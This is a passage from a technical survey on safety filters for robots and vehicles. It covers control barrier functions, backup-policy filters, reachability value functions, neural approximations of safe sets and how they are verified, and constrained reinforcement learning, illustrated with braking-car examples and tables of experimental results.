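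Ordinary barrier functions also have some robustness. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) studied what happens when the real dynamics differ from the model. If noise pushes the system slightly outside the safe set and the condition still has a solution there, the condition forces h back up toward zero. Suppose the car's designer assumed braking of only 2 m/s², so that h = p − v²/4. At 90 m and 20 m/s, h is −10, and the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² to return to the set. This works because the car can brake harder than the designer assumed. Just outside the maximal safe set, the brakes have no such reserve. With h = p − v²/10, the car at 39 m and the same speed would need to brake at 5.1 m/s², which is more than it can.

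### Several constraints at once

A car may have a wall ahead and a truck close behind. The barrier function for the wall might require braking of at least 4 m/s², while the one for the truck allows at most 2 m/s². Each function is valid on its own, but the optimization problem that includes both constraints has no solution. Using the smaller of the two functions as a single h does not solve this, because the states that are safe from both the wall and the truck need not form a controlled-invariant set.

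Staying in at least one of several sets is easier than staying in all of them, because the filter has to satisfy only one condition at a time. Engineers can therefore cover an irregular safe region with several simple shapes. Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, note that some earlier methods enforced several conditions at once where the shapes meet, which can leave too few permitted inputs. Their filter enforces one barrier function and switches to another when the current one leaves too little choice of input. The new function must leave clearly more choice than the old one, so the filter cannot switch back and forth infinitely often. They use sum-of-squares programs to check that a suitable function exists at every state in the region. In their experiments, this method covered a larger safe region than a single high-degree polynomial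 did.

### Getting stuck

A filter can keep a system safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. For example, suppose a robot is always commanded to move straight toward a goal behind a long flat wall. At the wall, the filter removes the part of the motion that points into the wall and leaves the sideways part, which carries the robot to the point on the wall nearest the goal. There the sideways part is zero, so the robot stops. If it is pushed slightly to one side, it slides back.

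Control theorists call such a point a stable equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes the problem. A round obstacle is less troublesome because, although a robot heading exactly for its centre stops, the slightest push sends it around the side.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives an exact test for where these points occur. The filter it studies can create them only on the boundary of the safe set, whereas some designs that put the task into the same program can also create them inside. The barrier condition doesn't guarantee progress, but a designer can use the test to find these points in advance and, for example, add a planner that chooses a way around the wall.

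### Simulating a backup policy

*Backup barrier functions* avoid the search for a formula. The engineer supplies a backup policy and a small base set in which that policy can keep the system safe forever, such as "stopped short of the wall". At each moment, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state for T seconds. The barrier function is

h_I(x) = min { min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ(θ,x)),  h_b(φ(T,x)) },

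where φ(θ,x) is the simulated state after θ seconds. The function h, which no longer has to be a barrier function itself, measures the distance from failure, and h_b is at or above zero on the base set. So h_I is at or above zero if the backup policy avoids failure throughout the simulation and ends in the base set.

If the car's backup policy is full braking and h = p, the smallest distance in the simulation is p − v²/10, which matches the exact formula. Gentler braking at 2 m/s² gives p − v²/4. The horizon T must also be long enough for the car to stop. With T = 3 s, a car at 20 m/s is still moving at 5 m/s when the fully braked simulation ends, so it doesn't count as safe even a kilometre from the wall.

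The resulting set is controlled-invariant because the backup policy keeps the system inside it. The policy also respects the actuators' limits, so the filter always has at least one permitted action. Checking a single manoeuvre against all the constraints in simulation also resolves conflicts between them. But the set contains only states from which this manoeuvre can keep the system safe. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, a longer horizon enlarges the set but adds constraints to the program, while a better backup policy, which may be a learned one, can enlarge the set without a longer horizon.

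The quadratic program needs the slope of h_I, so the filter must compute how a small change in the present state would alter the whole simulated trajectory. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) shows that the computed slope can be wrong even for an object that slows at a constant rate. A simulation with one-second steps can place the closest approach only at a whole second. At a speed of 3.4 m/s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the slope with respect to speed then comes out as 3 instead of 3.4, and it jumps as the speed changes. Fitting a smooth curve through the simulated points, as the paper does, reduces the error. The paper's method also needs no base set, but the horizon must then be long enough to include the most dangerous moment.

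Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid the slope altogether. Their filter blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup,  with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I)).

Far from the boundary, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the backup policy has full control, which is enough to prove that the system stays in the set. The parameter β sets how early the blending starts.

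Singletary and colleagues tested the filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024, with a backup policy that makes a level 180-degree turn. The pilot tried to break the limits, for instance by climbing toward a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descending toward a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the two altitudes, and the researchers count all 14 test points as successes. In a separate test, the filter capped the pilot's command at 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g. Their model predicts that the force never overshoots the command, so this was a small failure of the model's assumptions.

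Blending does not necessarily produce the smallest safe correction. Tonkens and Herbert describe such filters as a hand-tuned trade-off between safety and performance that can work poorly near the boundary.

### When a safety value function is a barrier function

The car's barrier function is also its safety value function V, and the Hamilton-Jacobi equation explains why V is generally a valid barrier function wherever it is differentiable. Neither entry in that equation can be negative, and once V has converged, the second entry is max_u min_d ∇V · f. The best control can therefore keep V from decreasing, and the barrier condition requires no more than that when V is at or above zero.

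However, the quadratic program requires a slope, and V has none at its kinks. Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, extend the barrier condition to such functions. At a kink, they apply the condition to every smooth function that touches h there from above. They prove that the continuous functions that pass this test are exactly those with the full barrier guarantee, which is that the system can stay in the set while approaching the boundary no faster than α allows. The pointwise maximum of two such functions also passes the test, which is consistent with staying in one of several safe sets being easier than staying in all of them.

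Even a smooth h may require a discontinuous controller. Hirsch and colleagues give the example of a point on a line that must stay between −1 and 1 and can move only left or right at full speed. The function 1 − x² satisfies the barrier condition, but a continuous controller must always choose the same direction, so the point eventually leaves the interval.

*Discounting* means giving more or less weight to margins that occur later. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares several versions over an unlimited horizon. Multiplying the margin at time t by e^(−γt) makes the equation easier to solve, because its solution is continuous and unique. But this weight shrinks every positive margin toward zero over time, so all safe states get the value zero and a filter can't use the value to detect that the boundary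 is near.

Multiplying the margin by e^(+γt) produces the barrier condition exactly and gives a *control barrier-value function*. Its value is the largest number B for which some control can keep the margin above Be^(−γt). With γ = 0.5, the car at 60 m and 20 m/s gets a value of 60, whereas V is 20, and a filter using the new value would not yet brake. Both values are zero at 40 m. Outside the safe set, the margin becomes negative at some point whatever the control, and if it stays negative, the growing weight drives the value to minus infinity. The function can therefore jump at the boundary, and its equation can have several solutions.

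Choi and colleagues avoid these problems by working forward from a chosen set of starting states. They compute the states that the system will inevitably enter from that set under the worst disturbance. The resulting value function is bounded, continuous and unique, and it satisfies the barrier condition wherever it is differentiable. The function can still have kinks, and if the boundary has one, the set may not be controlled-invariant. They therefore look for a smooth function that satisfies the equation as an inequality. Any such function is a valid barrier function, with a somewhat larger safe set.

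When time advances in discrete steps, the barrier condition compares h now with h at the next step, so it doesn't need the slope of h. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved that in this setting V is always a valid robust barrier function for the maximal safe set. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, using neural networks to approximate the values. Against a disturbance trained to make the robot fail, the barrier filter kept it safe in all 50 trials. A filter that switched to the backup action at the boundary kept it safe in 38% of trials, and without a filter it stayed safe in 16%. The proof covers only the exact V, so the robot results, which used an approximation, are only experimental evidence.

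### Repairing a poor barrier function

Reachability can also improve an existing barrier function. Tonkens and Herbert start the solver from the candidate h instead of the distance ℓ, then apply the usual updates. They proved that the result converges to a valid barrier function, except that it may not be differentiable everywhere, and that no update makes it less safe than the candidate. If the candidate was too cautious, its safe set can grow. If its safe set included states from which the system cannot stay safe, the updates remove them.

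The solver's starting point matters when a robot has to use the answer before the solver has finished. Starting from the cautious function p − v²/4 makes every intermediate answer safe, whereas the early answers from ℓ = p put the car's boundary far too close to the wall. In the cruise control simulation, the candidate ignored air and rolling resistance, which help a car slow down. The repaired function let the car hold its desired speed for longer before it had to slow behind the vehicle ahead. In a drone simulation, the hand-made candidate led to crashes on some tasks and blocked safe goals on others, and the repaired function avoided both problems.

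These updates still run on a grid, so they are still limited to about six state variables. Tonkens and Herbert reduced the drone's state from six variables to four by dropping its horizontal position and velocity.

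## Can a neural network stand in for an exact safe set?

For a system with 13 state variables, computing the safety value function on a grid with 100 points per axis would require 10²⁶ points. A neural network can approximate this function with fewer than a million adjustable numbers, called weights, and a safety filter can get the value and slope at any state from the network within milliseconds. However, the network can't be trained on exact values, because computing them would require the grid. The trained network will also contain errors, which are most dangerous near the boundary of the safe set.

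### Training on the equation itself

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, needs no examples of correct values. Its network takes a state and a time as input and outputs V. The training program picks random states and times, computes the slopes of V there, and inserts them into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. If V were exact, the smaller of the equation's two entries would be zero everywhere. Its actual value is the *residual*, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the residual's average size. According to *Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025), the computation required depends on how complicated the solution is rather than on the number of state variables.

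V must also equal the present margin ℓ at the end of the horizon. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that guarantees this by defining V = ℓ + τN, where τ is the time remaining and N is the network's output. Training starts at the end of the horizon and gradually extends to earlier times, much as a grid solver steps backward.

The size of the residual does not distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. Suppose a network has learned V = p − v²/12 for the car, as if the brakes could deliver 6 m/s² instead of 5. This error is dangerous because a car at 38 m and 20 m/s would count as safe, although it needs 40 m to stop. Under full braking, this V changes at the rate −v/6, so the residual at 20 m/s is −3.3. The cautious function V = p − v²/8 has a residual of +5 at the same speed. Since training uses only the size of the residual, it penalises the cautious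 function more.

In theory, the method tends to err in the dangerous direction, by overestimating V. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves that, without disturbances, a function that has the right values at the end of the horizon and satisfies the equation everywhere except at kinks can be above the true V but never below it. In practice, Givens and colleagues found that DeepReach's V was too high at about half of the states in a six-variable version of the aircraft pursuit problem.

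### Why a discount helps, and what it costs

Another way to train the network is to use its own prediction for the next time step as the target. In discrete time and without disturbances, the safety value function satisfies

V(x) = min { ℓ(x), max_u V(x′) },

where x′ is the state one step later under input u. This is a *Bellman equation*. The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next step on. The program starts with a guess for V, computes the right-hand side, trains the network to match it, and repeats.

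These rounds may never reach the right answer. For example, if ℓ is at least −50 everywhere, then V = −50 satisfies the equation at every state. A program that starts from this guess will keep it and classify every state as unsafe.

In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor δ slightly below one:

V(x) = (1 − δ) ℓ(x) + δ min { ℓ(x), max_u V(x′) }.

Each round now multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most δ, which makes the update a *contraction*. It therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated rounds approach that solution from any starting guess.

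But this solution is no longer the smallest future margin. For a braking car, whose distance to the wall only shrinks, it is a weighted average of the present and future distances, and the larger early distances raise it. With steps of 0.1 s and δ = 0.99, the boundary for a car at 20 m/s is about 35 m instead of 40 m. With δ = 0.999 it is 39.5 m, but the program takes about 4,600 rounds to reduce an error a hundredfold, compared with about 460 with δ = 0.99.

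*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary reinforcement learning instead. The learner gets a reward of 1 for each safe step, and the run ends at the first failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state that can stay safe forever has a value of 100, and one that must fail within ten steps has a value of at most 9.6, so a threshold between these values separates the two. Exact values would give a valid barrier function, but the trained ones did not. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, a standard network scored 493 out of 500 but satisfied the barrier conditions at only 48% of sampled states. Limiting its output to the range of possible values raised this to 75%. A high reward is therefore poor evidence that the learned values can serve as a certificate.

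### A contraction without a discount

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction in another way. They divide the horizon into time slices and train one network per slice, working backward from the end. When they train a slice, they already have V for the next one. Their update is

V(x,t) = min { ℓ(x), (1 − β) V(x, t + Δ_time) + β max_u V(x + f(x,u) Δ_space, t) },  with β = Δ_time / (Δ_time + Δ_space).

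The first V on the right comes from the finished slice, and only the second is a guess, so each round multiplies the error in the guess by at most β. If the two steps are equal, β is 1/2, and seven rounds reduce an error more than a hundredfold. Lee and colleagues proved that the exact solution of this update approaches the true V as both steps shrink to zero. The proof does not cover the network's errors, and the method does not yet handle disturbances.

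To make the remaining errors more likely to be cautious, the researchers also simulate the learned policy from each training state and train on the smaller of the simulated margin and the estimate from the update. They add extra training states near the current boundary.

Tests of the method used a quadrotor drone with 13 state variables and an artificial system with 40. The main measure was the *false-safe rate*, the share of states labelled safe from which the system fails in simulation. The rival method MPC-DeepReach adds simulated manoeuvres to DeepReach's training.

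| Method | False-safe, 13 variables | False-safe, 40 variables | Slices with the wrong number of boundary curves, 40 variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepReach | 3.71% | 6.60% | 58% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.24% | 3.04% | 27% |

MPC-DeepReach has the lowest false-safe rate on both systems, but the last column shows a weakness. The 40-variable system has a nearly exact solution to compare with, so Lee and colleagues could draw the true and learned boundaries on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. On 9% of the slices, MPC-DeepReach had no boundary and put the whole slice in one class. Contract2Reach always had a boundary, but its shape was wrong on more than a quarter of the slices.

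Scores based on volume miss such errors because they count random states, and these slices take up a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space. A filter acts at the boundary, so errors there matter far more than their volume suggests. The scores also compare the labelled set with the states that the network's own controller keeps safe, so a state that only a better controller could save does not count as an error.

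### Networks that err toward caution

Since some error is unavoidable, several researchers try to control its direction. They train the network to be a *subsolution*, a function W that meets two conditions. W must never exceed ℓ, and wherever W ≥ 0, the second entry of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation must also be ≥ 0. The best control can then stop W from falling, and because ℓ ≥ W, the system stays out of the failure set. Every state with W ≥ 0 is therefore safe. For the car, p − v²/8 meets both conditions, while p − v²/12 fails the second.

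A network can meet the first condition by design. Givens and colleagues define its output as ℓ minus a quantity that is always positive when time remains. They rely on training for the second condition, with a penalty that applies only when the entry falls below a small margin ε. With this penalty alone, the network could mark every state unsafe, and it did when they left out a further term that discourages this. They proved that the exact solution of their modified equation is never above the true V and at most ετ below it. The margin also compensates for errors in the dynamics model up to about the size of ε.

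In the six-variable pursuit problem, the ConDR method labelled 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach. The gain was much smaller when the networks served as filters. Starting from states known to be safe, the evading aircraft collided with a trained adversary in 7.8% of runs with ConDR and 9.8% with DeepReach. An exact filter would have prevented all of these collisions. In the three-variable version, against an adversary that simply chased it, the aircraft never collided with ConDR and collided in 4.6% of runs with DeepReach.

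DeepReach also needs retraining whenever the obstacles move, which Jang and Xiao address by capping ℓ at a small constant. The cap leaves the safe set unchanged but makes distant obstacles irrelevant. With a one-second horizon, a top speed of 20 m/s and a cap of 5 m, nothing more than 25 m away can affect the value. One network can therefore take the obstacles in a window around the robot as input and handle scenes of any size. If the window contains more than six obstacles, the program merges some into larger ones, which can only make the result more cautious. Training enlarges the labelled safe set as far as the subsolution conditions allow, and the program keeps searching for the obstacle arrangements that violate them most.

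They tested this on a quadrotor with ten state variables, starting runs from states that each network had labelled safe:

| Scene | Collisions, Jang and Xiao | Share of safe set recovered | Collisions, DeepReach trained per scene | Share of safe set recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few obstacles | 0.004% | 99.5% | 0.10% | 100% |
| Many obstacles | 0.16% | 79.3% | 0.29% | 99.7% |
| Large room | 0.025% | 96.4% | 13.2% | 99.8% |

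The trade-off between caution and coverage is clearest among many obstacles, where the network excluded a fifth of the safe set but had about half as many collisions. In 59% of the windows there, merging had produced spheres larger than any in the training data. No exact safe set exists for ten variables, so "recovered" refers to states from which at least one of about a thousand random control sequences avoided every obstacle. In the large room, a fairer comparison is an earlier method that also trains one network for many scenes. It collided in 0.18% of runs, so most of the gap to 13.2% is due to DeepReach's poor performance there. Jang and Xiao do not present their network as formally sound, because they checked the second condition only by experiment.

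### Training a barrier function

A barrier function has to work without a time limit, so a network for it can take the state alone as input. This removes the end of the horizon, where the correct value is known in DeepReach. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) point out in *VertexCBF* that any constant that never exceeds ℓ then satisfies the equation, so a useless function can have zero residual.

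The remedy is to add a modest number of labelled states. When the dynamics are linear in the input, the best input lies at a corner of the permitted range. To label a state, the program therefore simulates only sequences of corner inputs from that state and records the best worst-case margin it finds. A quadrotor with four inputs has 16 corners, which gives about 10¹² sequences of ten steps, so the program continues only the most promising ones at each step.

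Dropping sequences can only make a label too low, which is cautious, but too short a horizon can make it too high. With a three-second horizon, a car 38 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s gets a label of 0.5 m because it has not yet reached the wall when the horizon ends.

Training then minimises a weighted sum of the squared residual at many random states and the squared difference from the labels. As in ConDR, the network's output can only lower the value below ℓ. Derajić and colleagues tested the method on 15 systems with 2 to 13 state variables, and its average false-safe rate was below 1.2% on every system. Training on the residual alone worked for some simple systems but gave false-safe rates of 100% on a pendulum and 76% on a landing rocket. On the 13-variable quadrotor, adding the labels reduced the rate from 5.8% to 1.1%.

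They also tested a trained barrier function on a wheeled robot while one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed its path. The robot avoided them in all ten trials. The barrier value sometimes fell below zero because the real robot's tyres slipped and its sensors lagged. The researchers had allowed for this by training with obstacles a few centimetres too large.

Kim and colleagues keep the finite horizon and give the network an extra input, the decay rate γ from the barrier condition. An operator can then change how early the filter intervenes without retraining the network. Training took about seven hours for a nine-variable problem in which three cars must avoid one another. With γ = 0, the filter wrongly classified 0.8% of the test states as safe, compared with 28% for an established method of training neural barrier functions.

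The choice of training states matters too. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, compute trajectories that barely avoid failure and train on states along them. For a car driven at the limits of its grip on a race track, this sped up training and lowered the failure rate, and the resulting filter ran in about 3 ms.

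### Proving the condition for every state

All the error rates above come from simulated runs. A proof has to show that the trained h satisfies the barrier condition at every state where h ≥ 0, including the infinitely many that no test visited. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) formulates this as a check that, at every state in a box containing the safe set, either h is negative or some corner input satisfies the condition.

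A *satisfiability solver* such as dReal uses logic to search for a state that breaks the condition. It either finds one or shows that none exists, up to a small numerical tolerance. Li and colleagues write that such solvers scale poorly, in part because they make little use of graphics processors.

**Exact methods for ReLU networks** check this common type of network one linear piece at a time. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the whole network is linear wherever the same units are active. Checking every piece becomes difficult as networks grow. Twenty units have about a million on-off patterns, and three layers of 512 units, a typical size for DeepReach, have about 10⁴⁶², although most of these never occur. These methods also can't check the networks in DeepReach, VertexCBF and Reachability Barrier Networks, which use sine functions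 instead of ReLU units and so have no linear pieces.

*Bound propagation* gives up exactness for speed. It encloses each nonlinear unit between two straight lines and combines the lines layer by layer into a lower bound on the whole expression. If the bound is positive, so is the expression. A small example is

F(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.2, for x between −1 and 1.

The true minimum is 0.2. Any line sx with a slope s between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(x). With s = 0, the lower bound is −x/2 + 0.2, which falls to −0.3 at x = 1 and proves nothing. Splitting the range at zero raises the bound to 0.2 on both halves, because ReLU(x) is exactly 0 on the left and exactly x on the right. Choosing s = 1/2 also gives 0.2, without a split.

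The program α,β-CROWN first searches for a state that violates the condition, then tries one pass of bound propagation. It then repeatedly splits the boxes it could not settle, which is called *branch and bound*. Because each pass takes little longer than a training step, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The bounds also work with sine functions and with the slopes of h. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) found that a related method outperformed tools based on satisfiability solvers and could verify significantly larger networks.

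The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If a proof needs 16 pieces along each axis, a three-variable system has 4,096 boxes, a six-variable system about 17 million, and a 13-variable system about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. If a processor handles 200,000 boxes per second, the three-variable proof is almost instant, the six-variable proof takes about a minute and a half, and the 13-variable proof takes about 700 years. In practice, the program splits only where it has to, so a smooth function may need far fewer boxes. By default, α,β-CROWN stops after six minutes and returns "unknown" if it has found neither a proof nor a violation.

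Researchers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The bounds are differentiable with respect to the weights, so training can raise the lower bound directly. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, Li and colleagues report that a controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### What random tests can establish

Statistical checks avoid the exponential cost. Suppose a fraction q of the states violates the condition. The chance that N independent random states include no violation is (1 − q)^N. For N = 10,000, this chance drops to 0.1% when

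q = 1 − 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.00069.

If 10,000 random states show no violation, we can therefore be 99.9% confident that at most about 0.07% of states violate the condition. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so the test needs no more samples in 40 dimensions than in two. Reducing q tenfold takes ten times as many samples, and a bound of one in a million takes about 6.9 million.

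The result limits how many bad states there are, but not where they are. For the car, suppose the test states cover distances up to 200 m and speeds up to 40 m/s. A network places the boundary 2 m too close to the wall for speeds between 20 and 21 m/s and is correct everywhere else. Only 0.025% of the test region is wrong, and a test of 10,000 random states has about a one in twelve chance of missing it. But a driver who holds 20 m/s until the filter intervenes will reach the faulty region on every approach. The filter then brakes 38 m from the wall instead of 40 m, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. A proof by branch and bound would have failed on the box that contains this error, however small the error was.

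Statistical checks can also be used to correct a network's output. Givens and colleagues measured how much the network violated the subsolution conditions at 200,000 random points and set a bound just above the 99th percentile. With 99.9% confidence, the violation stays below that bound at 99% of points. They then enlarged the backward reachable tube to allow for violations up to the bound. In the three-variable pursuit problem, the true tube fills 8.6% of the state space, ConDR's corrected tube 9.7%, and DeepReach's 11.6%. Givens and colleagues point out that their theorem requires a bound that holds everywhere, so the corrected tube is not a formal certificate.

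Kim and colleagues tested whole trajectories instead. They ran three million simulations and compared the smallest distance between the cars in each with the network's prediction. They then used a form of conformal calibration, lowering V by a constant so that the remaining errors were rare enough. Before the correction, the filter wrongly treated 0.8% to 2.2% of the test states as safe, depending on γ. Afterwards it made no such errors, but it wrongly treated 7% to 16% as unsafe.

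## What does constrained reinforcement learning promise?

Constrained reinforcement learning needs no model of the dynamics, unlike most methods for training a network to approximate a safe set. It usually limits violations only on average. Newer methods use stricter conditions, but a neural network has to estimate whether they hold.

### A budget for harm

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the policy earns a reward r_t and incurs a cost c_t at each step t. The program looks for the policy that solves

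maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over all runs, or *episodes*, that the policy might produce, d is the cost limit, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that discounting penalises later violations less. With γ = 0.99, a violation 500 steps into an episode counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by using the undiscounted total cost over a fixed number of steps.

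### Putting a price on cost

Most programs solve this problem with the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the limit into a price. The price is a number λ, called the multiplier, and training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Train one critic to predict future reward and another to predict future cost.
3. Adjust the policy to increase predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost.
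4. Update the price to max{0, λ + η(C − d)}, where C is the measured average cost and η is a small step size.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the step size η is 0.01, and the policy's average cost is 65. The Lagrange multiplier then rises by 0.4 per round. Starting from zero, it reaches 2 after five rounds, so avoiding one unit of cost is worth two units of reward. If the average cost drops to 15, the multiplier falls by 0.1 per round.

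The penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) responds late because it depends on the sum of past excesses. It is low early in training, so the policy can break the limit for a long time. It keeps rising until the policy meets the limit, by which time it is often too high, and the policy becomes overcautious. The weight then falls until the policy breaks the limit again. Control engineers see the same problem in controllers that react only to accumulated error. In 2020, Adam Stooke and colleagues applied the engineers' remedy, a PID controller, which also responds to the present error and how fast it is changing.

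Two methods from 2026 address the same delay. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds an extra amount to the multiplier whenever the cost is over the limit. This amount is smaller where a slight change to the policy has a large effect on cost, so that the correction does not overshoot. It falls to zero once the policy is within the limit, so the solutions of the original problem stay the same. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) tries up to 63 small random changes to the policy's action in each training state. If the cost critic predicts a smaller excess over the limit for one of the changed actions, *SGPC* trains the policy toward that action. This guidance has its own multiplier, which never falls, so it returns at full strength as soon as the policy goes back over the limit.

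### Constrained Policy Optimization

Joshua Achiam and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which checks the limit at every update instead of adjusting a price. It uses the *cost advantage* A_c of an action, which is how much more future cost the action leads to than the current policy's average choice. As Belouadah and colleagues write it, the new policy must satisfy

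C + E[A_c] / (1 − γ) ≤ d,

where C is the current policy's cost. With C = 30, d = 25 and γ = 0.99, the new policy's actions must have an average cost advantage of −0.05 or lower. Among the policies that meet this condition, CPO picks the one with the largest estimated gain in reward. It considers only policies close to the current one, because the data come from the current policy and say little about very different ones.

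CPO has strong theoretical guarantees, but they depend on idealised assumptions, and each update takes a lot of computation. According to Belouadah and colleagues, simpler Lagrangian methods perform as well or better on common benchmarks. Researchers now mostly build on Lagrangian methods and use CPO as a baseline.

### What an average permits

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each step in violation adds 1 to the cost, and the limit on average cost per episode is 25. A policy commits no violations in 99 episodes out of 100 and is in violation at every step of the other. Its average cost is 1,000/100 = 10, which is within the limit. It would still comply if one episode in 40 were spent entirely in violation.

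Stricter constraints treat this policy differently. The table compares it, as policy A, with a policy B whose every episode costs 20.

| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost at most 25 | 10, passes | 20, passes |
| Cost above 25 in at most 2% of episodes | 1%, passes | 0%, passes |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes at most 25 | 200, fails | 20, passes |
| No violation at any step | Fails in 1% of episodes | Fails in every episode |

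A limit on probability doesn't account for how bad the rare episodes are, so Policy A would still pass if its bad episode had a cost of one million. A limit on conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst tail of episodes, accounts for severity, but only one episode in 20 provides data for it. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work on both kinds of limit.

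Forbidding violations at every step means setting the cost limit d to 0, which is hard to learn with a Lagrangian method. The average cost can't be negative, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. Violations also become rare as the policy improves, so they provide less training signal. For these reasons, several methods replace accumulated cost with an estimate of whether failure is avoidable.

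### Constraining reachability instead of cost

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic to predict the smallest safety margin that the current policy will reach:

V(x) = min { ℓ(x), V(x′) },

where x′ is the next state under that policy, not under the best control. The policy must keep V at or above zero in every starting state from which some policy can avoid failure. In the other starting states, reward doesn't count and the policy only has to make the worst violation as small as possible.

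Nobody knows in advance from which states a policy can stay safe, so Yu and colleagues train a network that gives each state its own multiplier. If the car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the policy brakes too late, V is negative and the multiplier rises until the policy learns to brake in time. At 30 m and the same speed, no policy can stop in time, so the multiplier rises to a preset cap, where it outweighs the reward. Yu and colleagues proved that training converges to a locally optimal policy if the critic learns fastest and the multiplier slowest. If the starting states cover the maximal safe set, a policy that meets the constraint stays safe when started anywhere in that set.

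The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and applies in the limit of infinite training. Ganai and colleagues point out that networks can forget what they have learned, which makes it hard to guarantee safety within a limited number of training steps. They also note that V doesn't guarantee recovery after a failure, because it depends only on the worst violation. A policy can keep committing smaller violations forever without changing V.

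*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses recovery from unsafe states and allows random dynamics. Its critic estimates the probability that a violation will ever happen under the safest policy. Where that probability is high, training minimises total cost instead of the worst violation. Without discounting, the total is finite only if the violations eventually stop, so minimising it returns the system to safety whenever that is possible.

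### What different critics predict

These critics can give very different answers about the same state. Suppose the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s and brakes fully. It reaches the wall after 2 s, still moving at 10 m/s. With steps of 0.1 s, γ = 0.99 and the impact speed as the cost, accurate critics would predict the following:

| What the critic predicts | Value for the car |
| --- | --- |
| Discounted future cost | 8.2 m/s |
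| Smallest future margin | −10 m |
| Probability of ever failing | 1 |
| Discounted time to the first failure, γ^N for N steps | 0.82 |
| Whether failure comes within 0.5 s | No |

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic on recorded runs to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fail within the next H steps. They store unsafe examples separately and keep replaying them so that the critic can still predict failures that have become rare. They train several such critics and give more weight to the pessimistic ones. A filter then slightly corrects the policy's action if the predicted safety would drop too fast.

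Under random pushes and on uneven ground, the robot succeeded more often with this filter than with a neural barrier function or no filter. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. Half a second may be enough warning for a robot losing its balance, but it is far too short for the car. When the car starts at 20 m/s, a crash can become unavoidable up to four seconds before impact.

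### Guarantees after a finite number of updates

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) proves a guarantee about each update, whereas many convergence proofs describe only where training ends up. Its critic generalises the discounted time to the first failure by also counting the severity of violations. The critic's value is zero exactly when the policy will never violate a constraint.

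An update that improves reward often increases risk. Suppose a policy has two adjustable weights, reward rises fastest in the direction (2, 0), and risk falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). A small step along their sum, (1, 1), increases reward but does not reduce risk. Hao and colleagues first remove from each direction the part that works against the other, which leaves (1, 1) and (0, 1). They then take a weighted mix of these, about (0.41, 1), and a small step in that direction increases reward and reduces risk.

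Every such update provably increases reward and reduces risk if the step is below a fixed size. Under a further assumption, the risk gets close to the lowest level the policy can reach after a finite number of updates, and stays close. However, the proofs require exact gradients, whereas training estimates them from samples. The risk is also an average over starting states, and its lowest level may not be zero.

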